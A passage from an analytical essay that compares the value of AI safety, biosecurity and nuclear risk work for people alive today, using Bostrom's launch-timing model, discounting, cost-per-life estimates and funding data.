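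A more basic problem is that the 2.5% death rate is too high for the first years of waiting. Applied to 8.2 billion people, it implies 205 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day add up to only 62 million, or 0.76% of the population. Deaths are concentrated late in life, so far fewer people would die in those early years than the model assumes. With 0.76% in the formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay is somewhat shorter because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

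The old and the young also have different interests. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, then under the formula someone with ten years left should accept a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since poor and sick people tend to have less time left and less to lose.

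If other medical advances slowed ageing first, everyone could wait longer for superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people knew age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they might launch superintelligence in 50 years, because fewer people would die during that wait than in ten years at today's death rates.

In his more elaborate models, most of the delay comes after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it in their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. The best plan is often to reach this stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are possible, the length of the pause should depend on their results rather than a fixed date.

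*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers another drawback of pausing, which is that AI systems a lab has already built may be dangerous while the lab waits. In its model, a month's pause is worthwhile if that month's research reduces later danger by more than the danger existing systems add during the month. The model counts only danger from AI, so it doesn't include deaths from ageing as a reason to hurry.

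### Bostrom's limits and his critics

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations, and it treats the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set. Real attempts to pause could go wrong. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to pause when it mattered. Development could move to less cautious countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power could keep growing, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, and people would never get the benefits of advanced AI.

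The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström isn't satisfied with these qualifications. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as merely the output of a calculation. He worries that policymakers and AI executives will take Bostrom's paper as advice.

That complaint is about how people will use the argument and doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Häggström's objection about preferences is stronger. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of everyone dying in return for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but people plausibly want more than a large expected number of years for themselves. Many also care about humanity continuing after they die.

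Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others who are already alive. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. If living people also want humanity to have a future, extinction would frustrate that preference, so even an analysis limited to their interests should count it. Shulman and Thornley's altruistic willingness to pay is one way to do so, and would lower the acceptable risk by an amount that depends on how strongly people feel.

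Häggström also asks who has agreed to the gamble. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, even after correctly calculating that the operation would lengthen the patient's life. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

### What very long lives do to the ranking

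Someone who dies in a pandemic before superintelligence arrives loses the chance of living 1,400 years, so that chance doesn't by itself make AI safety far more important than biosecurity.

Suppose people would live 1,400 more years after a successful launch of superintelligence and 40 more years without one. Making the system safe then gains 1,400 years for each person it saves from an AI catastrophe. Saving someone from an earlier pandemic gains 1,400 years only if superintelligence arrives in that person's lifetime and doesn't kill everyone. For example, if it has a 50% chance of arriving in time and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 40, or 650 years. This calculation ignores the few years before launch.

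| Chance superintelligence arrives in time | Chance it then kills everyone | Years gained per pandemic death prevented | Years gained per AI death prevented | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1,260 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 50% | 700 | 1,400 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 650 | 1,400 | 2.2 |

If superintelligence is almost certain to arrive and will probably go well, someone who dies in a pandemic or nuclear war loses nearly as much as someone killed by AI, and the ranking of AI safety against pandemic and nuclear risk reduction barely changes. AI safety gains more priority when the arrival is uncertain or the danger is large, but only by a factor of about two in these examples, even with the prospect of living 35 times as long.

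A factor of two can still reverse a close comparison. If catastrophes short of extinction kill 30% of people, the superforecasters' medians imply 74 million expected deaths from AI and 103 million from nuclear war. Multiplying AI's figure by 1.1 leaves nuclear war first, while multiplying it by 2.2 puts AI first. With 3% discounting, the 2.2 falls to about 1.4, and the two risks are roughly level. If the war came after superintelligence had extended people's lives, its victims would lose those longer lives too, so the multiplier would no longer raise AI's figure relative to nuclear war's.

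The prospect of life extension also affects which pandemic deaths matter most. Counting life-years normally lowers the value of preventing a pandemic like Covid, which mainly killed old people. But an 80-year-old who lived to see ageing reversed would gain about as much as a 20-year-old, so the gap between the value of saving older and younger people would shrink. The size of this effect depends on how many older people live long enough to benefit.

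### Safety research and delay are different purchases

The estimate of 1,400 years of life per AI death prevented assumes that people get safe superintelligence. If a permanent ban prevented the catastrophe instead, they would have 40 years each. By this measure, preventing an earlier pandemic death could be worth more than preventing an AI death through a ban.

A temporary delay could help or harm living people, depending on its length and how much it lowers extinction risk. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues for speed based on the interests of the billions of people alive today. It accepts a one-year delay that lowers extinction risk by 10 percentage points, but rejects a ten-year delay that lowers it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At 170,000 deaths a day, the toll would be about 620 million, still far more than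 the 82 million expected deaths that a one-point reduction would prevent.

The table uses the current death rate and assumes that superintelligence would immediately save everyone who would otherwise die. This assumption favours rapid AI development as much as possible, since new treatments take time to test and distribute.

| Measure | Expected deaths from AI prevented | Deaths while waiting | Net lives saved |
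|---|---|---|---|
| Research that cuts the risk by 1pp without delay | 82 million | 0 | 82 million |
| One-year delay that cuts it by 1pp | 82 million | 62 million | 20 million |
| One-year delay that cuts it by 10pp | 820 million | 62 million | 758 million |
| Ten-year delay that cuts it by 1pp | 82 million | 620 million | −538 million |

Each year of delay has to lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to break even. If superintelligence would at first save only half of the people who now die, the requirement falls to 0.38 points. Someone who expects no life extension would conclude that waiting loses hardly any lives by comparison, so even a small reduction in risk would justify the delay.

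The essay favours accelerating AI because it puts the extinction risk very low and doubts that delay would reduce it. It argues that aeroplanes, anaesthesia and electrical systems became safer as people used them widely, found faults and fixed them. That experience is less reassuring for AI, because its first serious failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it.

These disagreements are much more about delaying AI than about safety research. A donor who funds a campaign to pause AI has to decide whether superintelligence should arrive in five years or fifty, while one who funds better safety tests does not. The campaign's donor also has to consider whether it might backfire. Bostrom notes that even an unsuccessful campaign could help if governments funded more safety work as a compromise.

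Safety research can also make people willing to launch sooner. In Bostrom's basic model, if the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of about 19%. If safety work removed 50% each year, the best plan would be to wait 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3%. His formula gives a life expectancy of about 910 years under the first plan and 1,230 under the second.

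## How much does it matter when each risk arrives?

If only people alive today count, a disaster in 2036 is worse than an identical one in 2086, because most people alive today will have died of other causes by 2086. Discounting widens the gap. Together, these effects can make one risk several times as important as another of the same size. They strengthen the case for AI safety if most of the danger from AI falls in the next 15 years, and weaken it if the danger comes 30 years later.

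### How quickly the stakes shrink

Suppose the people alive today have anywhere from 0 to 80 years left, spread evenly, so the average is 40. After *t* years, a share 1 − t/80 of them are still alive. Those survivors have an average of (80 − t)/2 years left, which is the same fraction, 1 − t/80, of the original 40. A disaster that kills everyone at that point therefore destroys this share of the life-years it would destroy today:

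**life-years at stake = (1 − t/80)²**

After 20 years, three-quarters of the people alive today would remain, with an average of 30 years left each instead of 40, so 56% of the life-years would still be at stake. The share is 77% after 10 years, 39% after 30 and 6% after 60. It halves in about 23 years. An agency that values every death equally, regardless of age, would use 1 − t/80 rather than its square, which means the value falls more slowly.

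Real populations don't die off this evenly. In the model, 1.25% of people die in the first year. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses United Nations data, puts the actual figure for 2026 at 0.77%, because the world is young, with a median age of 31. About 78% of the people alive in 2025 should still be living in 2050, compared with 69% in the model. The UN projects a population of 9.66 billion in 2050 (Visic, *Population Projections by Country to 2100*), of whom 3.25 billion will be under 25 (Liu, 2024, *How many children under 5 worldwide?*). The other 6.41 billion were all alive in 2025, when the population was 8.23 billion.

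A closer approximation uses the actual age distribution from Statistics Times and assumes that everyone dies at exactly 80. The average person then has about 46 years left instead of 40. *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality* reports a similar estimate by Goldstein and Lee of 45.8 years for Americans in 2020.

| Years from now | Still alive: model | Still alive: age table | Life-years at stake: model | Life-years at stake: age table |
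|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 93% | 77% | 79% |
| 30 | 63% | 74% | 39% | 42% |
| 60 | 25% | 32% | 6% | 7% |

The model noticeably underestimates how many people alive today will survive to a given date. Its estimate of the share of their life-years remaining is nearly right, because it understates both the starting total and what is left later, so it is good enough for comparing risks. If medicine greatly extended people's lives in the meantime, that share would fall much more slowly.

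### Adding a discount rate

American regulators report results at discount rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 3%, a loss 30 years away counts for 41% of its value. Only 39% of the life-years are still at stake by then, so the combined weight is 0.39 × 0.41, or 16%.

| Years from now | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| 30 | 39% | 16% | 5% |
| 60 | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

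This method can count mortality twice. People prefer benefits now partly because they might not live to enjoy later ones, but the model already accounts for this by removing the people who die. Bostrom also models deaths separately, so his discount rate covers only *pure time preference*, which means caring less about something simply because it happens later. Official rates come from the returns on savings and investments, and savers presumably consider their own mortality, so these rates probably include some mortality risk.

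The overlap can't be very large, because fewer than 1% of people die each year. Subtracting the full 0.77% annual death rate from a 3% discount rate leaves 2.23%, which raises the weight at 30 years from 16% to 20%. The table also counts all the years a victim loses as if they fell on the day of the disaster. Discounting each year from when the person would have lived it also gives a weight of about 20%, with the rate still at 3%. Neither correction comes close to cancelling the effect of a 30-year wait.

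### Three risks of the same size

Three hypothetical risks each have a 1% chance of killing everyone at some point in the next 75 years. The AI risk is spread evenly over the next 15 years. The pandemic risk is the same every year. The late-century risk is spread evenly between 45 and 75 years from now, perhaps because it depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet. If timing made no difference, each would mean 82 million expected deaths.

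The table shows the average weight for each risk over the years when it could occur, so 100% would mean that the whole risk fell today. It also includes a version in which the AI risk comes 30 years later.

| Risk | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, over the next 15 years | 82% | 68% | 54% |
| Pandemics, constant for 75 years | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| AI, 30 to 45 years from now | 29% | 10% | 2.5% |
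| Late-century risk, 45 to 75 years from now | 7% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

Without discounting, the early AI risk is 2.3 times as important as the pandemic risk, although both have the same chance of killing everyone. With a discount rate of 3%, it is 3.1 times as important, and with a rate of 7%, it is 3.9 times as important.

Delaying the AI risk by 30 years puts pandemics first at every discount rate. A fifth of the pandemic risk falls in the next 15 years, when nearly everyone who counts is still alive, but none of the delayed AI risk does. For the two to rank equally again, the AI risk would have to be 1.25 times as large as the pandemic risk with no discounting, 2.2 times as large at a 3% discount rate, and 5.5 times as large at 7%.

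The order is the same with the real age table, where the weights without discounting are 84% for early AI, 37% for pandemics and 31% for later AI. Counting deaths instead of life-years narrows the gap. In the simple model, later AI and pandemics then tie at 53% without discounting, and any discounting puts pandemics ahead.

At a 7% discount rate, the early AI risk is about 250 times as important as the late-century one, so a government that used this rate and counted only living people would have very little reason to prepare for a danger in the 2080s.

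A single average for the whole century is a fair way to judge purchases that last, such as research findings or a treaty, but it is less fair to programmes that a government pays for every year. Money spent running a wastewater monitoring network this year provides protection this year, when the weight is close to 100%, while AI safety research that prevents a disaster 12 years from now gets a weight of 72%. But a year of monitoring covers only one seventy-fifth of the pandemic risk in the example, so whether it is the better purchase depends on what that year costs.

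### Which profile fits AI?

Among the AI experts who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's survey in May and June 2026, half of the median risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 falls after 2050, under both rapid and slow progress. These experts therefore didn't expect nearly all of the danger to come within 15 years.

Spreading the risk evenly between the forecast dates (2030, 2050 and 2100) gives an undiscounted weight of 46% for rapid progress and 44% for slow progress, compared with 36% for a constant risk up to 2100. On these forecasts, timing makes AI about 1.3 times as important as a constant risk of the same size, well below the 2.3 in the invented example. The ratio would be somewhat higher if most of the later risk came soon after 2050.

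Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk within the next decade fits the early profile much better, as does the view that the danger is largely over once people have built superintelligence safely. The experts' medians suggest that many expect the danger to persist, or think the decisive systems could still be decades away.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected AI risk to come later than nuclear risk. They placed about 34% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 before 2050, compared with 46% of the nuclear risk. Counting from today, the formula gives AI a weight of about 37% and nuclear war about 43%, so timing slightly strengthens nuclear war's lead in their forecasts.

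The superforecasters turned out to underestimate AI progress, which is a good reason to move some of the risk earlier. A profile between the constant and early ones looks most plausible for AI, with a timing advantage nearer 1.3 than 2.3 for anyone who accepts the 2026 medians. People who expect superintelligence within a few years can reasonably use 2.3.

### A short horizon

If only people alive now count, the value of reducing a risk in a given year depends on when you judge it. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and removes the same small share of the extinction risk each year. Judged from today, its spending in 2036 does 77% as much good as this year's, and its spending in 2086 does 6% as much. But decision-makers in 2086 will count everyone alive then, and will give that year's spending full weight.

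This view therefore supports different plans depending on when someone applies it. Today it gives little reason to save money for 2086, even though it will certainly support spending that money when 2086 comes. For the same reason, it undervalues projects that take a long time to produce benefits, such as training a generation of biosecurity researchers.

Taken literally, the cut-off is stricter than most people would want. Statistics Times estimates that there will be 132.5 million births in 2026. Five years from now, every child under five will have been born after today, so the only benefits that would count from a plan to start vaccinating babies in 2031 would be those to parents and others alive today who were spared grief or infection. Many people who reject longtermism would still want to protect those babies.

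### Who will exist anyway?

A wider view counts everyone who will exist regardless of the choice. If someone hides a bomb under a city with a timer set for 120 years, probably nobody alive today will be there when it explodes, but the wider view still counts the deaths of the people it kills. Like the stricter view, it gives no weight to the descendants those people would have had, so it is still far from longtermism, which treats the loss of all future generations as a reason to prevent extinction.

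On the wider view, the number of people at risk grows with time. Visic gives UN projections that the population will rise from 8.30 billion in 2026 to 9.85 billion in 2055 and 10.19 billion in 2070. Later victims would be older on average. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) projects that the share of people aged 65 and over will rise from 10.5% in 2025 to 19.6% in 2060. But the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that life expectancy at birth will also rise, from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. These changes partly offset one another, so the total life-years at stake should change far less than in the simple model, where they fall 94% over 60 years.

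If that total stays level, timing matters only because of the discount rate. Without discounting, the four risks in the invented example have equal weights. At a 3% discount rate, the weights are 81% for early AI risk, 40% for constant pandemic risk, 33% for later AI risk and 18% for the late-century risk. Early AI risk still weighs the most and later AI risk still weighs less than pandemic risk, but the late-century risk weighs about twelve times as much as it did when only people alive today counted.

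The wider view has a serious problem with identity, which Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons*. Who gets born depends on exactly when each child is conceived, and any large policy affects that timing by changing people's jobs, journeys and evenings at home. Even announcing a new safety programme could eventually change which children are born. Hardly anyone not yet conceived will exist *regardless* of the choice, so if the view is about particular individuals, it counts almost the same people as the stricter one.

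Supporters can avoid this by counting whoever is alive at a given date, whether or not they would be the same people under every policy. If 10 billion people will be alive in 2070 whether a government funds a programme or not, their safety counts, even if the programme changes who they are. This gives up part of the original idea that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone in particular. The approach is also less clear when policies change the size of the population as well as its members.

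### If every generation did the same

The stricter view may also be self-defeating, because almost every generation can end up worse off if all of them follow it. Suppose each generation can spend 1% of its income on a defence that saves the next generation from losing 3%. If every generation considers only itself, none pays and each loses 3%. If they all pay, every generation after the first loses only 1%.

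The exception is the first generation, which gives up 1% and still suffers its own 3% loss because no earlier generation acted to prevent it. A strict defender of the view can therefore reply that the example doesn't give people alive today a reason to start. Generations also overlap. Roughly three-quarters of people alive now should still be alive in 30 years, so many investments that seem to benefit only the next generation partly protect the people who make them.

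Many people who sympathise with the view would rather widen it than insist on that reply, because they don't want to conclude that a bomb is harmless if its timer is long enough. Nor do they want to conclude that climate policy and town planning matter only for people already alive.

Counting future people as well as those alive today reduces the priority AI risk gains from arriving early. In the invented example, the early AI risk falls from 3.1 times to twice as important as the pandemic risk at a 3% discount rate. With no discounting, it falls from 2.3 times as important to equally important.

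## How many lives does extra money save in each field?

Published estimates of the cost of saving a living person by preventing a catastrophe range from about $125 to more than $100,000. In the most direct comparison of AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear work, much of the spread comes from the assumed cost of removing 1% of a risk, which is little more than a guess for AI and nuclear war.

### Biosecurity at $250 billion a century

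Many later estimates borrow from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). It prices a single programme, which would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there for a century. The programme would cost about $250 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. The formula is:

**cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)**

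C is the cost of the programme, N is the number of disasters expected in the century, L is the number of life-years lost in each one, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes. The World Bank estimated that such health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set R at 20% for small attacks but only 1% for extinction, because anyone who wanted to kill everybody would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures.

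They estimate the chance of extinction in three ways. The first uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.05% from natural pandemics and 2% from engineered ones. The second multiplies the yearly chance that research on dangerous pathogens causes a pandemic by a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic is existential, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". The third extends the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks up to 5 billion deaths, and assumes that a tenth of disasters that large end in extinction.

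With future generations included, a life-year costs between 12 cents and $1,600. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also try discounting the future, which raises the survey-based cost to between $1,300 and $52,000 at a 5% rate. But a discount rate still counts babies born next year. To count only people alive today, we can set L to 8.2 billion people with 40 years left each, or 328 billion life-years:

| Basis for the extinction risk | Risk per century | Cost per life-year, living people only |
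|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05–2% | $3,800–152,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005–0.014% | $540,000–1.5 million |
| Accidents and misuse of research | 0.00016–0.008% | $950,000–48 million |

The US health department values a life-year at about $611,000. If the survey is right, the programme would save a life-year for far less than that, but in most other cases it would cost more.

### Which of Thorstad's criticisms survive

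The philosopher David Thorstad argues that models like this one greatly exaggerate the value of preventing extinction. He objects that they assume a programme lowers the risk in every future century, when money spent now probably lowers it only in this one. They also leave out background risk, which is the risk that something else wipes out the people a programme saves. And longtermist estimates tend to assume that the population will grow to fill the space available, although most demographers expect it to start shrinking by about 2100.

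Thorstad corrects the first two errors with a simple formula. Let *b* be the extinction risk from biology per century and *r* the extinction risk from everything. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, cutting this century's *b* by 1% gains:

**10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ *r* life-years**

Here 10¹² is the number of life-years in one century, and a species that faces a risk of *r* per century lasts about 1/*r* centuries on average. If *b* is 2% and *r* is 20%, the cost of a life-year rises from 12.5 cents to $250.

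When only people alive today count, 10¹² ÷ *r* becomes 328 billion, and most of the criticism no longer applies. Background risk still matters a little, since people saved from a pandemic could die in another catastrophe, but a 20% risk per century shortens the average remaining life by only about 6%. Population changes after 2100 hardly matter.

The objection to long periods is still partly right, because many people alive today will die of other causes before the century ends. If a catastrophe is equally likely in any year of the century, and people alive today are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years from death, it would take on average only 27% of their remaining life-years. Lifland's comparison doesn't adjust for this in any of the three fields, so adjusting would change the ranking only if some risks come earlier than others.

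Thorstad's doubts about the evidence still fully apply. He told Ajeya Cotra that the biological threats people describe to him aren't very plausible. In response, Snyder-Beattie cited *mirror life*, which he would consider an existential risk if the world were unprepared. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. The costs in the table above differ by a factor of more than 12,000, entirely because of the extinction risk.

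### Lewis's $9,200

Gregory Lewis asked in 2018 whether preventing extinction is worth much to someone who gives future people no weight. He took 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion life-years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove 1% of that risk. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis thought this compared badly with the best global health programmes but well with healthcare in rich countries.

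His inputs suggest a cost below $9,200 per life-year. Removing 1% of a yearly risk of 0.01% saves 247,000 expected life-years, at about $4,000 each. The average benefit in his model was 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 each. The $9,200 seems to be the average of the cost per life-year across many simulations, and a few simulations with tiny benefits can raise that average a lot. A funder who wants to save as many life-years as possible should divide the cost by the average benefit.

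On the other hand, Lewis took his cost figure roughly from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose programme costs $2.5 billion a year, not $1 billion. At that cost, his central inputs give about $10,000 per life-year, so $9,200 may be about right for that programme, though mostly by coincidence.

One commenter on Lewis's estimate thought spending on AI safety would save lives for much less money. If $1 billion lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9.9%, it saves an average of one life for every $125. Another commenter, who had helped build a similar model, admitted that the model's figure for what research achieves was "just pulled from the air".

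### Reworking Lifland's comparison

Lifland's 2022 comparison estimates that saving the life of one person alive today costs $375 through AI safety, $1,000 through biosecurity, $1,250 through nuclear work and $4,500 through bed nets. The table shows where the first three estimates come from.

| Field | Expected deaths | Price of removing 1% of the risk | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10% × 8 billion = 800 million | $3 billion | $375 |
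| Biosecurity, as calculated | 3% × 8 billion = 240 million | $250 billion | $104,167 |
| Biosecurity, after adjustment | 240 million | $2.4 billion (implied) | $1,000 |
| Nuclear work | 40% × 5 billion = 2 billion | $25 billion | $1,250 |

The calculated cost of saving a life through biosecurity is more than 20 times the cost with bed nets. Lifland cut the biosecurity figure about a hundredfold because Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their estimate conservative, and because the same work also prevents smaller pandemics. Those are fair reasons for some reduction, but Lifland chose the size of the cut by judgement.

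Lifland said he assumed nuclear work was as tractable as biosecurity, but he used a cost of $25 billion for each 1% of the risk removed, a tenth of the biosecurity figure. At $250 billion, nuclear work costs $12,500 per life saved, more than bed nets do.

The AI figure is based on an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed the spending would last 30 years. He wasn't sure whether the estimate meant 1% of the existing risk or one percentage point, and used the first reading. If it meant one percentage point, saving a life through AI safety would cost $37.50.

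If removing 1% of a risk costs the same in every field, nuclear work saves the most lives per dollar, whatever that cost is. AI safety costs 2.5 times as much per life saved as nuclear work, and biosecurity costs more than eight times as much. All three save lives for less money than bed nets do if removing 1% of a risk costs $3 billion, but none does at $250 billion.

Nuclear work does this well only because Lifland expects 2 billion deaths from nuclear war, 6 to 50 times as many as the 2022 tournament's forecasts imply. If we instead use 228 million expected deaths, one of the figures based on the nuclear experts' forecasts, his $25 billion price works out to about $11,000 per life saved.

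His table also lists existential-risk work in general at $125 to $1,250 per life. A commenter pointed out that this range came from a proposed bar for funding projects. It doesn't show that any project meets the bar.

### Putting smaller pandemics into the price

We can replace part of the hundredfold cut with a calculation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's categories jump from disasters with up to 100,000 deaths straight to extinction, leaving out pandemics like Covid and the 1918 flu. If better health systems prevent 20% of the deaths from those pandemics, and 1% of the deaths from Ord's 3% existential risk, the same $2.5 billion a year achieves this:

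| Estimate of smaller pandemics | Deaths prevented a year, smaller pandemics | Deaths prevented a year, extinction | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues | 48,000 | 24,600 | $34,000 |
| Fan and colleagues | 144,000 | 24,600 | $15,000 |
| Madhav and colleagues | 500,000 | 24,600 | $4,800 |

Counting smaller pandemics therefore justifies dividing the $104,167 cost per life by about 3 to 22, which gives roughly $4,700 to $35,000. On the most pessimistic view of pandemics, the programme is about as cost-effective as bed nets. To reach $1,000 per life, biosecurity needs projects 5 to 34 times as cost-effective as general improvements to health systems. That is conceivable, because the programme wasn't designed to stop the worst pandemics, and targeted projects may well do better. Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention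 had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year.

### When biosecurity comes first

Since lives saved per dollar depend on expected deaths and tractability, biosecurity saves more lives than AI safety when:

**biosecurity's tractability ÷ AI safety's tractability > AI's expected deaths ÷ pandemics' expected deaths**

Biosecurity ranks first when its lead over AI safety in tractability is larger than AI's lead in expected deaths. The size of AI's lead depends on whose forecasts we use. For the tournament forecasts in the table, we assume that catastrophes short of extinction kill 30% of people, and we add 53 million deaths by 2100 from smaller pandemics.

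| Forecast | How many times as tractable biosecurity must be |
|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.8 |
| Tournament experts | 2.3 |
| Ord, existential risk only | 3.3 |
| Cotra, existential risk only | 7–30 |

Anyone who accepts the superforecasters' numbers should fund biosecurity first, even if a dollar removes a slightly smaller share of biological risk than of AI risk. The last two rows assume that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, which favours AI safety. If an AI catastrophe instead kills half of humanity on average, while a biological one still kills everyone, Cotra's middle figures of 25% for AI and 2% for biology imply about 1 billion expected deaths from AI and 164 million from pathogens. Adding the 53 million expected deaths from smaller pandemics lowers the advantage biosecurity needs to about five, meaning that it saves as many lives per dollar as AI safety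 if a dollar removes about five times as large a share of biological risk as of AI risk.

Cotra believes the practical advantage is large enough for some generalists, such as people good at operations, writing or conceptual research, to switch to biosecurity. She thinks biosecurity has plenty of concrete work that could "take a big bite out of the problem", such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. In AI, especially outside technical research, she finds it much harder to tell whether a project helps at all. She added that biology isn't her field and that she was partly relying on other people's judgement of how large the risk is.

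Cotra's figure for biological risk includes attacks by people who use AI, but leaves out an AI system using a pathogen to take over. Biosecurity could help against that too, so the comparison slightly understates its value. Lifland replied that comparing percentages leaves out AI's other effects on the future, such as who holds power once it arrives. Cotra answered that most generalists in AI work on takeover or ordinary misuse anyway. Lifland's objection is also weaker if only people alive today count, because a better distant future then has no value.

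Her advice is about people's time, though, and unlike money, the value of someone's time to a field depends on their skills. An engineer who can build respirators may be worth far more to biosecurity than their salary, while a machine-learning researcher may have little to offer there.

### Who is already paying

Funding for AI safety is growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose giving totalled about $570 million in 2025 and is expected to total $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because the funders give to one another, and they leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. This count misses many people, particularly academics.

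More than half of the 2026 money comes from a single foundation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (expected) |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million (by September) |

Governments pay for most biosecurity. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026, and world spending on disease outbreaks at around $130 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley put American biosecurity spending in 2019 at only $3 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on which spending counts as biosecurity. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which helps countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February.

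Even so, large funding gaps remain. The American agency that develops vaccines, drugs and tests for health emergencies gets about $1.8 billion a year. The proposed budget in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* would give it $33.2 billion over three years, about six times as much per year.

Nuclear risk reduction receives very little private money. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, put philanthropic funding at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest philanthropic funder, has given about $180 million since 1983, or roughly $4 million a year. It now leads a two-year, $10.2 million consortium. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* describes the consortium as an attempt to address long-standing funding problems. According to Longview Philanthropy's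 *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the first round drew nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million, while promising proposals totaled more than $68 million.

Those proposals are better evidence for giving to nuclear work than the small total is, since a small total could also reflect a lack of good ideas. Funders judged the proposals promising but couldn't pay for 92% of them by value. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving reports that staff time is the main limit on how much it can do, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A small donor's extra dollar may therefore wait to be spent, unless it goes to a project that large funders have missed.

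### How quickly returns fall

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is probably very cost-effective. But he expects total spending to reach at least tens of billions over the next few decades, and guesses that additional money will then do 10 to 100 times less good. For example, removing the first percentage point of risk might cost $10 billion, and removing the next might cost $100 billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about $120 per life for the first point and $1,200 for the second. Because these estimates are so fragile, Todd sees a good chance that GiveWell's charities save present lives more cheaply than donations to existential-risk work.

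His best guess is that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of spending removes about the same amount of risk. The next dollar is worth half as much in a field with twice the budget. Another researcher had used the same assumption to show that AI safety beats GiveWell's charities, but only for about the first $3 billion. The funders on Manifund's list will have given about $2.4 billion in 2025 and 2026 alone.

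If doubling the budget removes the same *share* of the risk in every field, we can rank the fields by expected deaths divided by current spending. The table uses the tournament experts' forecasts and adds 53 million deaths from smaller pandemics.

| Field and money counted | Expected deaths | Yearly spending | Expected deaths per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear work, donors | 228 million | $47 million | 4.9 |
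| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving only | 206 million | $150 million | 1.4 |
| AI safety, donors | 467 million | $1.85 billion | 0.25 |
| Biosecurity, with US biodefence | 206 million | $27 billion | 0.008 |

Biosecurity moves from well above AI safety to far below it once American government money counts. The superforecasters' numbers give the same order.

Routine government spending on outbreaks probably does little against a pathogen designed to kill everyone, so a longtermist can reasonably ignore much of it when judging how neglected biosecurity is. But it does help against ordinary pandemics, which may cause most of the expected deaths among people now alive. The claim that biosecurity is neglected is therefore weaker when only people alive today count, and applies best to specific gaps such as stockpiles of protective equipment. The nuclear row has a similar weakness because it leaves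 out government spending on arms control.

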